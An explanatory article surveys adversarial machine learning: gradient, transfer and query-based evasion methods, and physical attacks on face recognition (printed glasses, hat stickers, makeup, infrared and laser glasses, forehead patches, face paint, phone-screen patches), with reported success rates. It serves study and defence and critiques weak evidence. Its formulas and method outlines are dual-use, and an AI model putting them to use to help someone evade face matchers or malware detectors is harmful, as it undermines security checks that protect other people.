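# Machine learning as an attack surface in facial recognition, malware detection and robotics

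## Learned classifiers and how adversarial inputs are computed

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the way computer systems learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. The attacks matter wherever somebody benefits from a wrong answer. A person on a watch list wants the camera to miss him, and a criminal wants a scanner to pass a malicious program. Robots add a physical risk, since misreading a sign can lead to a wrong movement. All of these systems make at least one decision using a model, which is a mathematical function with anywhere from a few hundred to billions of adjustable numbers that a training procedure has fitted to examples. An attacker who controls part of the model's input can often change its output, even though the surrounding software works as intended.

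An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately altered to make a learned model get it wrong. An *evasion attack* alters inputs while the model is in use and leaves the model itself unchanged. A *poisoning attack* corrupts the data the model learns from.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces evasion back to work from 1988 and to work on spam filters from 2004. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) presents a taxonomy of attacks on learning systems. In 2013, two groups independently found that they could compute adversarial examples efficiently by using the slopes of a model's own score. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, reposted 2017) mainly covers malicious PDF files.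 *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy and colleagues, 2013) covers image recognition and introduced the term "adversarial examples". A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reduced the computation to one step and proposed a reason why it works.

### From input to score to decision

A classifier sorts inputs into classes. It cannot work on a photograph or a program as such, so software first turns the object into a list of numbers, the feature vector. For a greyscale image these can simply be the brightness values of the pixels. For a PDF file they might be counts of how often certain keywords occur in the file's structure, which is the representation that Biggio and colleagues attacked. From the feature vector x the model computes a score. In a linear model, the simplest kind, the score is a weighted sum:

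g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b by lowering the *loss*, a number that grows as the scores for labelled examples move away from the right answers. A neural network computes many weighted sums in layers, with a simple non-linear function after each, but it also produces a score. The classifier then compares the score with a *decision threshold*. The PDF detector classifies a file with a negative score as legitimate and any other file as malicious. When there are many classes, the model computes one score per class and chooses the class with the highest score.

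A malware detector with a lower threshold catches more malware but also blocks more harmless files. Biggio and colleagues set theirs so that 0.5% of legitimate PDFs raised a false alarm, then counted how many malicious ones got through. A malicious file that scores just below the threshold will be caught if the operator lowers the threshold slightly, so the researchers assumed an attacker who lowers the file's score as far as the permitted changes allow.

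Adversarial examples exploit the gap between a classifier's task and the data used to train it, rather than a software bug in the usual sense. An engineer can fix a buffer overflow by finding and correcting the line of code that departs from what the programmer meant. A classifier that fails on an adversarial example has no such line, since its weights are the ones the training procedure was supposed to find, and they give good answers on the test data. Training keeps the classifier's score sensible near the training data but, as Biggio and colleagues point out, hardly constrains it farther away. Goodfellow and colleagues likened such models to a Potemkin village because they work well on naturally occurring data but are unreliable on other inputs.

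Repair is a different job as well. Retraining changes the whole function at once, and nobody can check the new function on every possible input. Vassilev and colleagues note that the learning algorithms in wide use have no security proofs of the kind that some cryptography has, so most countermeasures rest on having worked so far. (The same systems also contain ordinary software with ordinary bugs, and an attacker may well prefer those.)

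### A face matcher, a malware detector and a robot

A face matcher usually compares faces rather than sorting them into fixed classes, since operators enrol new people all the time. One model finds the face in the camera image, software crops and straightens it, and a neural network turns the result into an *embedding*, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. After training, photographs of the same person give embeddings that lie closer together than those of different people. At enrolment the system stores an embedding, the *template*. Later it computes the similarity between a new embedding and the template, and declares a match if the similarity exceeds the threshold. A passport gate makes one such comparison, while a police search makes one for every template in a gallery. An attacker may want to lower the similarity to their own template, which is *dodging*, or raise the similarity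 to a particular other person's template, which is *impersonation*. Impersonation is usually harder because the embedding has to fall inside one small region, while dodging only requires it to fall outside one.

A malware detector separates malicious programs and documents from harmless ones. *Static analysis* examines a file's header fields, imported functions and raw bytes without running it. *Dynamic analysis* runs the program in an isolated environment and examines its behaviour. In both cases, software extracts features from the evidence and a model turns them into a score. Antivirus products also use other checks, such as lists of known malicious files, so a program that evades the learned classifier may still be caught. The attacker writes the entire input, which gives them more control than anyone has over a camera image. The defender can tolerate very few false alarms, because a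 typical computer holds many thousands of harmless files for every malicious one, and this limits how strict the detection threshold can be.

A robot senses and acts in a continuous loop. Cameras and other sensors, such as lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, supply data many times a second. Perception models identify objects or free space in the data, a planner chooses a path or an action, and a controller drives the motors. The next frame reflects what the robot has just done. In some recent designs, a single *vision-language-action model* (VLA) replaces much of this chain and turns camera images and a verbal instruction directly into movements. Attackers usually alter the robot's surroundings, with a sticker, a light or a spoken sentence, rather than its internal data. An error in one frame may do no harm because the next frame can correct it, so an effective attack usually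 has to work over many frames, at changing distances and angles.

### What the attacker wants, controls and knows

NIST's taxonomy starts from three traditional attacker goals in computer security: making a system unavailable, making it produce wrong outputs (an integrity violation), and getting confidential information out of it. Evasion violates integrity while the model is in use. Poisoning happens during training, and it violates integrity when the attacker wants particular errors, or availability when the attacker wants a useless model. In *model extraction*, the attacker sends inputs, records outputs and infers details of the model. This violates confidentiality, which the field mostly calls privacy. Against a face matcher or a malware detector, extraction is often a means to evasion, since the attacker can study a good copy of the model at leisure.

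Different attacks require different kinds of access. Evasion requires only control over the input when the model is used. Data poisoning requires control over some of the training data. A backdoor is a behaviour that the attacker plants during training and that appears only with a chosen trigger, so it requires both kinds of control. Vassilev and colleagues also list control over the model's parameters, control over its source code, and *query access*, the ability to send inputs and see the answers. They note that in some settings an attacker can insert training examples but cannot choose their labels.

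An attacker's knowledge varies separately from their access. A *white-box* attacker knows the architecture, the parameters and the training data. A *black-box* attacker has at most query access. The taxonomy calls the cases in between *gray-box*. For example, an attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters, or may know how the system extracts features and have similar data. Vassilev and colleagues highlight the second case for cybersecurity, where feature extraction comes before the model. They also explain that researchers keep studying white-box attacks, although few real attackers know so much, because these attacks measure the worst case. A defence that withstands only uninformed attackers may still fail against better-informed ones. A white-box success rate is an upper figure, and an outsider who shows a sticker to a camera without access to the model should expect a lower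 one.

### One step along the gradient

A white-box attacker can use the *gradient* of the loss to choose changes to an input instead of trying them at random. The gradient of a function lists how fast its output rises as each of its inputs increases slightly. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights, using the gradient with respect to those weights, which an efficient procedure called backpropagation computes. The same procedure can compute the gradient with respect to the input with a similar amount of computation, and the attacker uses that gradient to change the input so that the loss rises.

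Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the *fast gradient sign method*:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, L the loss and ∇ₓ L the gradient of the loss with respect to x. The sign function reduces each component of the gradient to +1 or −1, and ε is the most that any value in x may change. Each value therefore moves up or down by the full ε, whichever raises the loss.

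A linear classifier shows how tiny changes to an input can flip a decision. Suppose the classifier has 10,000 inputs, such as the pixels of a 100-by-100 greyscale image with brightness from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An image scores 2.0, and the decision threshold is zero. The attacker can change each pixel by 0.03, which is between seven and eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Lowering a pixel with a positive weight, or raising one with a negative weight, takes 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003 off the score. Across all 10,000 pixels these reductions add up to 3.0, so the score falls from 2.0 to −1.0 and the decision flips.

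If a coin flip decides whether each pixel moves up or down by 0.03, each contribution still has size 0.0003, but about half raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical net change (the standard deviation) grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so here it is 0.0003 × √10,000 = 0.03. To cross the threshold, the random change would have to be about 67 times its typical size, which for practical purposes never happens. A classifier can therefore withstand random camera noise at this level and still fail on a deliberate change of equal size.

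In general, if ε is the permitted change to each input, m the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs, the worst-case change shifts the score by ε·m·n. A random change shifts it by about ε·m·√n when the weights have similar sizes, so the worst case is about √n times larger. With 100 inputs instead of 10,000 and everything else equal, the worst case would move the score by only 0.03. This is why Goodfellow and colleagues argue that high dimension and linear behaviour are enough to produce adversarial inputs, without any unusual flaw in the network.

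The measurements are consistent with this explanation. A linear model (logistic regression) that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% misclassified 99% of the images after the one-step change with ε at 0.25. On all ten digits, with the same ε, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of 0.25 is large and plainly visible, but people still read the digits without difficulty. Much smaller changes can cause errors on photographs. In the paper's best-known demonstration, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

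It is less clear how far the linear explanation extends to deep networks. If it held exactly, an image and its one-step adversarial version would lie in one region where the network behaves as a linear function. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that the two lie in different linear regions, with more bends along the adversarial direction than along a random one. This is evidence against the explanation as a literal description of such networks. The arithmetic above still holds for linear models, and the method still works on deep ones, evidently because the slope at the starting point remains a good enough guide over a short distance. NIST's taxonomy mentions another possible explanation, that models rely on patterns that predict the label in the training data but that human vision does not use. Researchers have not settled why adversarial examples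 exist, but none of the attacks depends on knowing why.

### Many small steps

On a linear model one step in the gradient's direction is already the most damaging change possible. On a curved function the slopes alter along the way. *Projected gradient descent* therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it in this form:

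xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε. The symbol Π stands for projection: after each step, any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value goes back to the edge of the permitted range. (The name says descent although the loss goes up, because the method descends on the negative of the loss.)

The set of changes an attacker may make matters as much as the step rule. Mądry and colleagues define this set, S, before asking whether a model is secure. For images, S usually allows each pixel to change by at most ε. The attacker looks for the change in S that produces the greatest loss, and the model is robust for that input if its decision is still correct under that change. A claim of robustness is therefore not well defined unless it specifies S. The choice of S is also a convention. A pair of printed glasses changes a few pixels greatly and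 leaves the rest unchanged, so a guarantee about small changes across the whole image does not cover it.

This kind of hill-climbing can get stuck on a minor peak. To test how serious the problem is, Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different points, but with nearly the same loss and no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients will find much stronger adversarial examples than projected gradient descent does, and the method became a standard benchmark. They added that there may be rare points with much higher loss that gradient methods do not find.

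A gradient-based attack can fail because the gradient gives it no direction to follow, even when the model can be evaded. Biggio and colleagues found this with PDF detectors, which they trained on 500 files at a time. A linear classifier failed almost every time after an attacker added five to ten keywords. Small neural networks seemed much harder to evade because their scores were almost flat around most malicious files, which left the gradient close to zero. The researchers then added a second term to the attacker's objective that drew the altered file towards regions where legitimate files are common, and evasion of the neural networks rose markedly. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. According to Vassilev and colleagues, later defences that hid or flattened gradients were also defeated.

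### Patterns that survive angle and light

The attacks described so far assume that the attacker can feed exact numbers to the model, but someone who holds a printed pattern up to a camera cannot. The printer, lighting, viewing angle and sensor all alter the values, often by more than the attacker did. In early tests, ordinary adversarial images stopped working after a modest shift of viewpoint, and some researchers concluded that real systems might not be at risk.

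Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered by putting the distortions into the optimisation. Their method, *expectation over transformation*, looks for one altered input x′ that does well on average over many random views:

maximise the average over t of [ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Each t is one possible transformation, such as a 12-degree rotation in dim light with sensor noise. The first term is large when the model assigns the transformed input to the class the attacker wants. The second term penalizes visible difference from the original, which d measures and λ weights. At each step, the computer draws a few new random transformations, computes the gradient through each and follows the average. A change that helps from one angle but hurts from another cancels out, leaving a pattern that works from most angles.

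The method extends to solid objects because rendering can be one of the transformations. For a fixed pose, each pixel of the rendered image is a weighted sum of pixels in the object's surface texture, plus a constant. The gradient therefore passes through the renderer to the texture.

Athalye and colleagues tested this on Inception-v3, a standard network for recognising everyday objects. For 1,000 flat images under simulated rotation, rescaling, noise and changes of brightness, the network gave the attacker's randomly chosen label in 96.4% of views on average. For 200 simulated solid objects the average was 83.4%, but results varied widely and the attack barely worked on some objects. They then had a turtle and a baseball 3D-printed in colour and took 100 photographs of each. The network labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, something else wrong in 16 and a turtle in two. It labelled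 the baseball an espresso in 59, something else wrong in 31 and a baseball in ten. It had labelled prints without the adversarial texture correctly every time.

That result showed that a physical adversarial object can exist. It is weaker evidence of how easily an outsider could make one for a working system, because the test involved only two objects and one network, and the researchers knew all of the network's parameters. A pattern that must work under a wider range of transformations also requires larger changes, so one that works from every side is usually visible. The solid objects needed colour changes about a hundred times greater per pixel than the flat images did.

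### Attacks without the gradient

A black-box attacker cannot run backpropagation through a model on someone else's server. If the server returns scores, however, the attacker can estimate the slopes by altering the input slightly, querying again and seeing how the score changes. Researchers call this *zeroth-order optimisation*. Altering one input at a time is too slow to be practical, since the example above would need at least 10,000 queries for a single gradient. The changes in score can also be too small to detect. Moving one pixel by 0.1 would shift that score by 0.001, which disappears if the system rounds to two decimals. Moving all the pixels at once in a random pattern shifts it by about 0.1, which the attacker can detect, and a few hundred such random probes already give a rough direction. Practical methods build on probes of this kind or on other search strategies that need few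 queries.

Some systems return only the decision. An attacker can then start from an input that already gets the wrong label and move it in small steps towards the one he wants to disguise, keeping each step only if the label stays wrong. The search follows the boundary between the two classes until it reaches an input that looks nearly like the original. Each query gives the attacker less information, so this method tends to need more queries. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which makes an online service with an open interface a realistic target. That many queries are harder to make at a door camera, where each one requires a person to stand in front of the lens with a new printout.

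The remaining route, the *transfer attack*, needs few queries or none. The attacker trains a substitute model, computes adversarial examples against it with full knowledge of its workings, and presents them to the real target. This works because, according to *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, one network's adversarial examples also tend to mislead networks with a different number of layers, different settings or different training data. Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute on 100 PDF files labelled by the target. Evasive files computed against it succeeded only slightly less often than those computed against the target itself, though the attacker in this test knew the features and the type of classifier.

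Adversarial examples computed against a substitute model usually fool the target less often than examples computed against the target itself. Goodfellow and colleagues computed adversarial digits against a network hardened by training on such examples, and an ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of them, compared with 89.4% of those computed directly against an ordinary network. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which this drop was affected by the target's own vulnerability and the substitute's complexity. Different models trained for the same task seem to have partly the same class boundaries, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer at all.

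Substitutes also make it possible to attack models that have no useful gradient. A decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions, gives a score that stays constant and then jumps, so its slope is zero nearly everywhere. *Wild Patterns* (2017) notes that an attacker can run the usual algorithm against a differentiable substitute and use the result against the original model. Lacking gradients therefore does not protect a malware detector built from trees.

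### Why pixels move freely and program bytes do not

All these methods produce a list of numbers, but an attacker needs an actual object, such as an image file, a pair of glasses or a program that runs. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the space of such objects the *problem space* and the space of feature vectors the *feature space*. A function φ maps each object to its feature vector. After computing a point in feature space, the attacker must find an object that φ maps to that point, which may be difficult or impossible.

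The difficulty hardly arises for digital images. Pixel values vary almost continuously, every combination of them between 0 and 255 is a valid picture, and a small change to one does not affect the others. Even when a network computes its own internal features, the gradient can still be computed back to the pixels. A camera adds a stage, because the attacker then changes an object rather than its picture. But rendering is a smooth operation, so Athalye and colleagues could compute the gradient through it too.

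This method does not carry over directly to programs. A byte in an executable file may be part of an instruction, an address or a length field, and increasing it slightly can crash the program. The function φ for software is typically neither invertible nor differentiable. Many programs share one feature vector, many feature vectors correspond to no program, and there is no gradient to follow from the features back to the code. Inserting code to raise one count also adds other features, which Pierazzi and colleagues call *side-effect features*, and these may move the score in the wrong direction. Keyword counts in a PDF are easier to manipulate because an attacker can add keywords almost freely, though removing one tends to corrupt the file.

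Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on a real adversarial object. First, the attacker can make only certain changes, and in software can often only add to the program. Second, the altered object must keep its meaning, so malware must still do its damage. No general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing, so in practice the attacker runs tests and compares the outputs. Third, the object must look plausible to a person who inspects it. Fourth, the changes must survive any processing that comes before the model, such as image compression or the removal of code that never runs.

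These demands explain why an attack that succeeds on feature vectors may not correspond to any working program, and why many early results on malware are weaker evidence than they seem. Attacks are still possible, but the attacker has to try permitted edits to the program itself, with the feature-space gradient as a rough guide at best. This is slower than adjusting the pixels of an image, but Pierazzi and colleagues still generated thousands of evasive Android apps automatically, taking a few minutes each on average.

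## Glasses, patches and makeup that fool a face matcher

Anything an attacker wears can change a face matcher's decision only if its effect lasts through every step, from detecting the face to comparing the match score with the threshold.

### From camera frame to decision

The detector that finds the face also marks landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth. If it finds no face, the later steps never run. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion*, classify this as denial of service rather than dodging, because hiding the face often gains an attacker nothing. For example, some gates at stadiums and exhibition halls check visitors against a block list and open only when the camera has found a face that matches nobody on it, so a visitor whose face isn't detected can't get in.

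The landmarks guide the cropping and straightening, and the crop that results is small. ArcFace, a recognition network that much of this research attacks, takes images of 112 by 112 pixels, so fine detail in a printed pattern is gone before it reaches the network. The system compares the resulting embedding with the template by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

If the two embeddings are pictured as arrows, this number depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose that two photographs of one person score 0.7, that strangers score about 0, and that the threshold is 0.4. A dodger then has to take more than 0.3 off the score against his own template, while an impersonator has to add 0.4 to the score against somebody else's. (Real values vary with the network and the photographs.)

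The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. The *false non-match rate* is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that score below it. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. Operators usually set the threshold to achieve a false match rate they consider acceptable, and tolerate the resulting false non-matches.

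In a one-to-one check, the false match rate is the chance that a random stranger passes as the enrolled person. In a search of N templates with a false match rate p, the probability of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, if the comparisons are independent. With a rate of one in a million and a gallery of a million faces, someone who is not in the gallery has a chance of 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, of matching at least one person who is. To bring this down to 1%, the operator needs a false match rate of about one in 100 million, and so a much higher similarity threshold. A higher threshold makes it harder to impersonate a chosen person but easier to avoid being recognized, so an attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold.

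### What the attacker optimises

Tong, Chen and colleagues, in *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face recognition systems, write both goals as optimisation problems. With cosine similarity as the measure, they come to this:

dodging: minimise over δ cos( f(x + M·δ), f(x_own) )

impersonation: maximise over δ cos( f(x + M·δ), f(x_target) )

Here f is the network that computes embeddings, x is the attacker's photograph, δ is the change to it, and x_own and x_target are enrolled photographs of the attacker and of the victim. M is a mask of ones and zeros that confines the change to the area an accessory covers, such as glasses frames. The pixels inside that area may take any value.

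A face search reports whoever in the gallery scores highest, so an attack's success also depends on other people's scores. Cohen and Sharif (2023) tested several objectives against such a matcher in *Accessorize in the Dark*. Moving the attacker's embedding towards the victim's succeeded in 84% of digital trials. Success rose to 91% when they also moved it away from the attacker's own template and from those of everyone who scored close to the victim. For dodging, lowering the similarity to the attacker's own template was enough every time, but also moving the embedding towards the nearest other person gave a wider margin, which is useful because printing and photographing the pattern will reduce it.

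### Printed eyeglass frames

Most of this work builds on *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016). People had already fooled face recognition with masks and heavy makeup, but a guard would notice those. The researchers wanted an attack that bystanders would overlook and the wearer could plausibly deny, so they chose eyeglass frames.

The researchers attacked neural networks whose internals they knew. One was a published 39-layer network that recognises 2,622 celebrities. No celebrity was available to wear the glasses, so the researchers reused most of its layers in two more networks, which they trained on about 40 photographs per person. One of these recognised ten people and the other 143. Both were trained to recognise the three authors who would act as attackers, because failing to identify someone a network had not been trained on would not show that the glasses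 worked. The two networks correctly identified people in about 97% of unaltered photographs.

To survive printing, a pattern has to satisfy more than the attack objective. Left alone, the optimisation produces speckle, with neighbouring pixels of very different colours, which a printer smears and a camera blurs. The 2016 method therefore penalises *total variation*, the amount by which neighbouring pixels differ. Cohen and Sharif write their version as

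TV(x) = Σ [ (xᵢ,ⱼ − xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (xᵢ,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² ]

where i and j number the rows and columns of pixels. A smooth pattern of large blotches has a low value. A further penalty, the *non-printability score*, grows with each colour that the printer cannot reproduce. In Cohen and Sharif's greyscale version it is zero for any pixel inside the range that their printer and camera could reproduce, and it rises with the distance outside it. The whole objective is then the attack score, averaged over varied views of the wearer, minus a weighted amount of each penalty.

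All three wearers of the printed frames dodged recognition at least 80% of the time. Impersonation results varied more. A white man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of attempts, and a South Asian woman passed as a Middle Eastern man in 88%, but a Middle Eastern man passed as the actor Clive Owen in only 16.13%. The paper also reports impersonation against a commercial service whose internals the researchers did not know. According to Biometric Update's *CMU researchers develop glasses that dupe facial recognition*, they fooled that service, Face++, in every test, but with glasses edited onto photographs, not worn in front of a camera.

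A follow-up paper, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), generalises the idea that such an object must meet several demands at once. "Inconspicuous" is hard to write as a formula, so the team trained a generator network on pictures of real eyeglasses, as Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) describe in *Face De-Identification*.

Cohen and Sharif extended the glasses attack to near-infrared cameras, which many access-control systems use because they work in the dark. Some researchers had expected near-infrared systems to be safer because infrared images vary less. The pair tested six models on three people wearing 3D-printed frames with printed textures. Dodging succeeded in every digital trial and in 98% of the photographs of the wearers. Impersonation of randomly chosen targets succeeded in 78% of photographs on average, but the rate fell to 37% for a model trained to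 resist such patches.

### How much the attacker has to know

Those rates belong to attackers who knew the network. Tong and colleagues measured what happens as that knowledge shrinks. They fitted simulated glasses, stickers and face masks to photographs of 100 people and attacked five systems. An attacker who lacked the network's design or its training data built substitutes and relied on transfer. For dodging with glasses, the success rates were these:

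| Target system | Knows neither | Knows training data | Knows network design | Knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| FaceNet | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| ArcFace, 18 layers | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| ArcFace, 50 layers | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| ArcFace, 101 layers | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.98 |

The design of the network matters far more than its training data, which is a problem for defenders because many products build on a few published designs. The table also shows that a near-perfect white-box result is a poor guide to an outsider's chances of success. Nobody wore these accessories, so even the lower figures leave out the losses from printing and photographing them.

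All five systems in the table choose from a fixed list of people known at training time, as Sharif's networks did. Most real matchers compare embeddings and can enrol anyone. Tong and colleagues found these more vulnerable to glasses, stickers and masks, though less vulnerable to faint noise over the whole image. When the attacker knew nothing about the target system, glasses dodged the embedding version of VGGFace in 79% of trials and that of FaceNet in 54%. Embedding systems are probably easier to dodge because the attacker only has to score below a threshold, whereas a fixed list requires making another person the best match. Tong and colleagues set their threshold at a false match rate of one in a thousand, and a stricter one would presumably have made dodging even easier.

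### Hats, makeup and printed faces

Glasses cover little of the face, about 8% of the image in Cohen and Sharif's tests, and later attackers looked for a larger area to alter. AdvHat, a 2019 attack on ArcFace by Stepan Komkov and Aleksandr Petiushko, uses a rectangular sticker on the front of a hat. Wang and colleagues note that AdvHat stickers covering 10% of the image outperformed ones covering 6%. In another sticker attack they cite, the success rate rose from 10% to 90% when coverage increased from 0.5% to 2.5%. Larger stickers are more conspicuous, and a printed sticker cannot adapt to changes in lighting.

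Makeup covers much of the face and looks ordinary, but nobody applies it with pixel accuracy. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have mostly studied makeup for impersonation and have struggled to make it work on real faces. The paper describes one method, ImU, that uses lipstick and other natural changes of style to impersonate someone. ImU needs photographs of the wearer and the person being impersonated, and a new optimisation for each user.

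AT3D replaces the flat pattern with a 3D shape. It uses a *3D morphable model*, which describes any face statistically with a limited set of coefficients for form and texture. The attack adjusts those coefficients instead of individual pixels, so every candidate still looks like a plausible piece of a face. The attacker then 3D-prints the result and wears it. According to Borsukiewicz and colleagues, this method transfers better to unknown systems and can also get past checks that detect false faces by their flat or lifeless material. However, it requires special printing and a close fit. Wei and colleagues attribute part of its success to modelling the whole capture chain. Patterns designed without accounting for lens blur, sensor noise, white balance and image compression lose much of their effect before the image reaches the network.

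### Infrared light

A camera sensor typically responds to wavelengths up to about 1,000 nanometres, while people can see only up to about 700. Light between those limits can change the image without anyone noticing. *Invisible Mask* (2018) used three infrared LEDs under the peak of a cap to cast dots onto the wearer's face, and reported 100% success at dodging. Wang and colleagues are sceptical because the impersonation tests involved one attacker and four successful targets, and because they think the dodging mostly kept the detector from finding a face.

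The Agile attack mounts a small laser diode on a pair of glasses and points it at the camera instead of the face. Inside the lens, the beam forms rings and a bright spot that blur the image and raise its red values. At low power, this shifts the face's embedding slightly, sometimes into the region that matches another person. At higher power, the face matches nobody, and at still higher power, the detector fails to detect the face.

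Only a narrow range of power settings works. Five wearers each tried 190 settings against FaceNet, and on average only 18 let them avoid being recognised. Impersonating a chosen person by trial and error almost never worked. Fifteen wearers tried all the settings against five targets, a total of 2,850 attempts per target, and got between zero and 22 matches for each. Two of the targets never matched. Matching just anybody was much easier, because a larger database gives each attempt more chances to match. All 15 wearers could pass as at least one person in a database of 1,000.

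Agile uses simulation to improve on trial and error. The researchers modelled the ring pattern, added it to photographs of the attackers, and searched for power settings and attacker–victim pairs that worked in the simulation. As an example, they give 80% success within eight seconds for an attacker who knows the network, the enrolled faces and the camera. It helps if he can also choose which accomplice to send. The researchers say the attack also worked against commercial recognition models when the attacker knew less. These results all assume a face 20 to 60 centimetres from the lens, which fits a door terminal but not a surveillance camera on a ceiling.

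### A patch built from scores alone

In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) built GaP, a grey forehead patch meant to work for any wearer. They designed it without knowledge of the model's internals, using only the similarity scores that an ArcFace model returned. The search starts with a blank patch. In each round, the computer tries a few dozen random soft-edged blobs and keeps the one that most lowers the wearer's similarity to himself. Because the blobs are smooth, the method needs no separate penalty for speckle.

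On photographs from a standard test set, the patch made ArcFace reject 80.7% of true matches. It also worked on two networks not used in the search, FaceNet (86.4%) and SphereFace (98.9%). As a control, a piece of a stranger's forehead pasted in the same place made FaceNet reject 68.2% of true matches, but ArcFace only 5.7%. The search therefore accounts for nearly all of the patch's effect on ArcFace, whereas most of its effect on FaceNet comes from simply changing the forehead.

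Ten people then wore printed patches and walked towards a camera, indoors and outdoors. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. The paper gives no figures for people wearing a blank patch or a stranger's forehead, so it is unclear how much of the FaceNet result the pattern itself caused.

Kaznacheev and colleagues did not test a commercial system. Their search took roughly 10,000 queries by one count in the paper and 20,000 by another. At the 20 requests a minute they quote for the free tier of Microsoft's face service, 20,000 queries would take nearly 17 hours, which is slow but feasible. They concede that a human observer would probably notice the patch.

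### Face paint

Borsukiewicz and colleagues wanted a pattern that a protester could paint on in a few minutes. They used only stripes and chevrons and optimised just the colours, width and angle. With so few parameters, a sloppy copy still resembles the original. They optimised patterns on four networks and tested the best ones on ten. They used an image generator to add the paint to photographs and preview how it would look on a real face.

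The best pattern cut average recognition accuracy to 26% on those generated images. Then 20 volunteers had their faces painted, and the team took 1,120 photographs. In these, accuracy was 80% with the same pattern, compared with 99.5% for bare faces and 94.9% for a random pattern. Most of the drop came from the optimisation, but the drop on the generated images had been several times larger.

The results also varied widely between networks. One version of FaceNet recognised only 49% of the painted faces, while a small network called IResNet18 recognised 97%. The paper concludes that transformers, a newer type of network, resist the attack better than convolutional ones. The results on generated images clearly support this, but on real faces two convolutional networks, IResNet18 and IResNet100, did better than all three transformers.

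Several volunteers mentioned that Face ID would not unlock their phones while their faces were painted. The researchers suspect that Apple's threshold is unusually strict, which would make false rejections more common and false matches rarer. But nobody counted the failures, and a phone can reject a face for other reasons, such as failing its check for a live person.

### A pattern on a phone screen

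*From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack called DiPA on a commercial camera whose workings the team could not inspect. The attack displays a patch on a smartphone held near the mouth. The team computed patches for each user against three open networks (ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace), reasoning that a patch that misleads all three is more likely to mislead a fourth.

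Five volunteers each showed the camera five patches on a phone, making five attempts with each patch. The camera failed to identify them correctly in 48% of the 125 attempts, and in 56% with a variant that included the smoothness penalty. Three older attacks, also shown on the phone, caused failures in 24% to 28% of attempts. The camera still detected a face in the picture, and Leonenkova and colleagues say a blank screen or a random pattern did not stop it from working properly.

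Their results do not support their argument that a bright screen makes the smoothness penalty unnecessary and that dropping it helps transfer. The smoothed patches did better on the camera by ten attempts out of 125, a gap small enough to be chance, and slightly better on Face++ and a fourth open network, so there is no sign that the penalty hurts. For Face++ they report only similarities, 0.755 at best compared with 0.784 for the best older attack. They give no threshold, so it is impossible to tell whether Face++ would have rejected anyone.

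### Few wearers and helpful conditions

Three people wore Sharif's glasses, three wore the infrared glasses, five held the phone and ten wore the forehead patch. Percentages from groups this small look more precise than they are. If an attack works for all three people who try it, its true success rate could still be as low as 37%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Taking more photographs of the same wearers adds little to a test of these attacks. Cohen and Sharif took ten of each attacker in each impersonation test. In 14 of the 18 tests, all ten photographs gave the same result, success in 12 tests and failure in two. The outcome evidently depends on the combination of attacker, victim and network. The 66.66% success rate for one of their models, for example, means that two attackers always succeeded and one never did.

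Attack patterns also transfer less well between networks in the physical world. Digital dodging patterns computed against Cohen and Sharif's main family of networks fooled a network of a different design about 40% of the time. When printed and worn, they fooled it in 0% to 13% of photographs.

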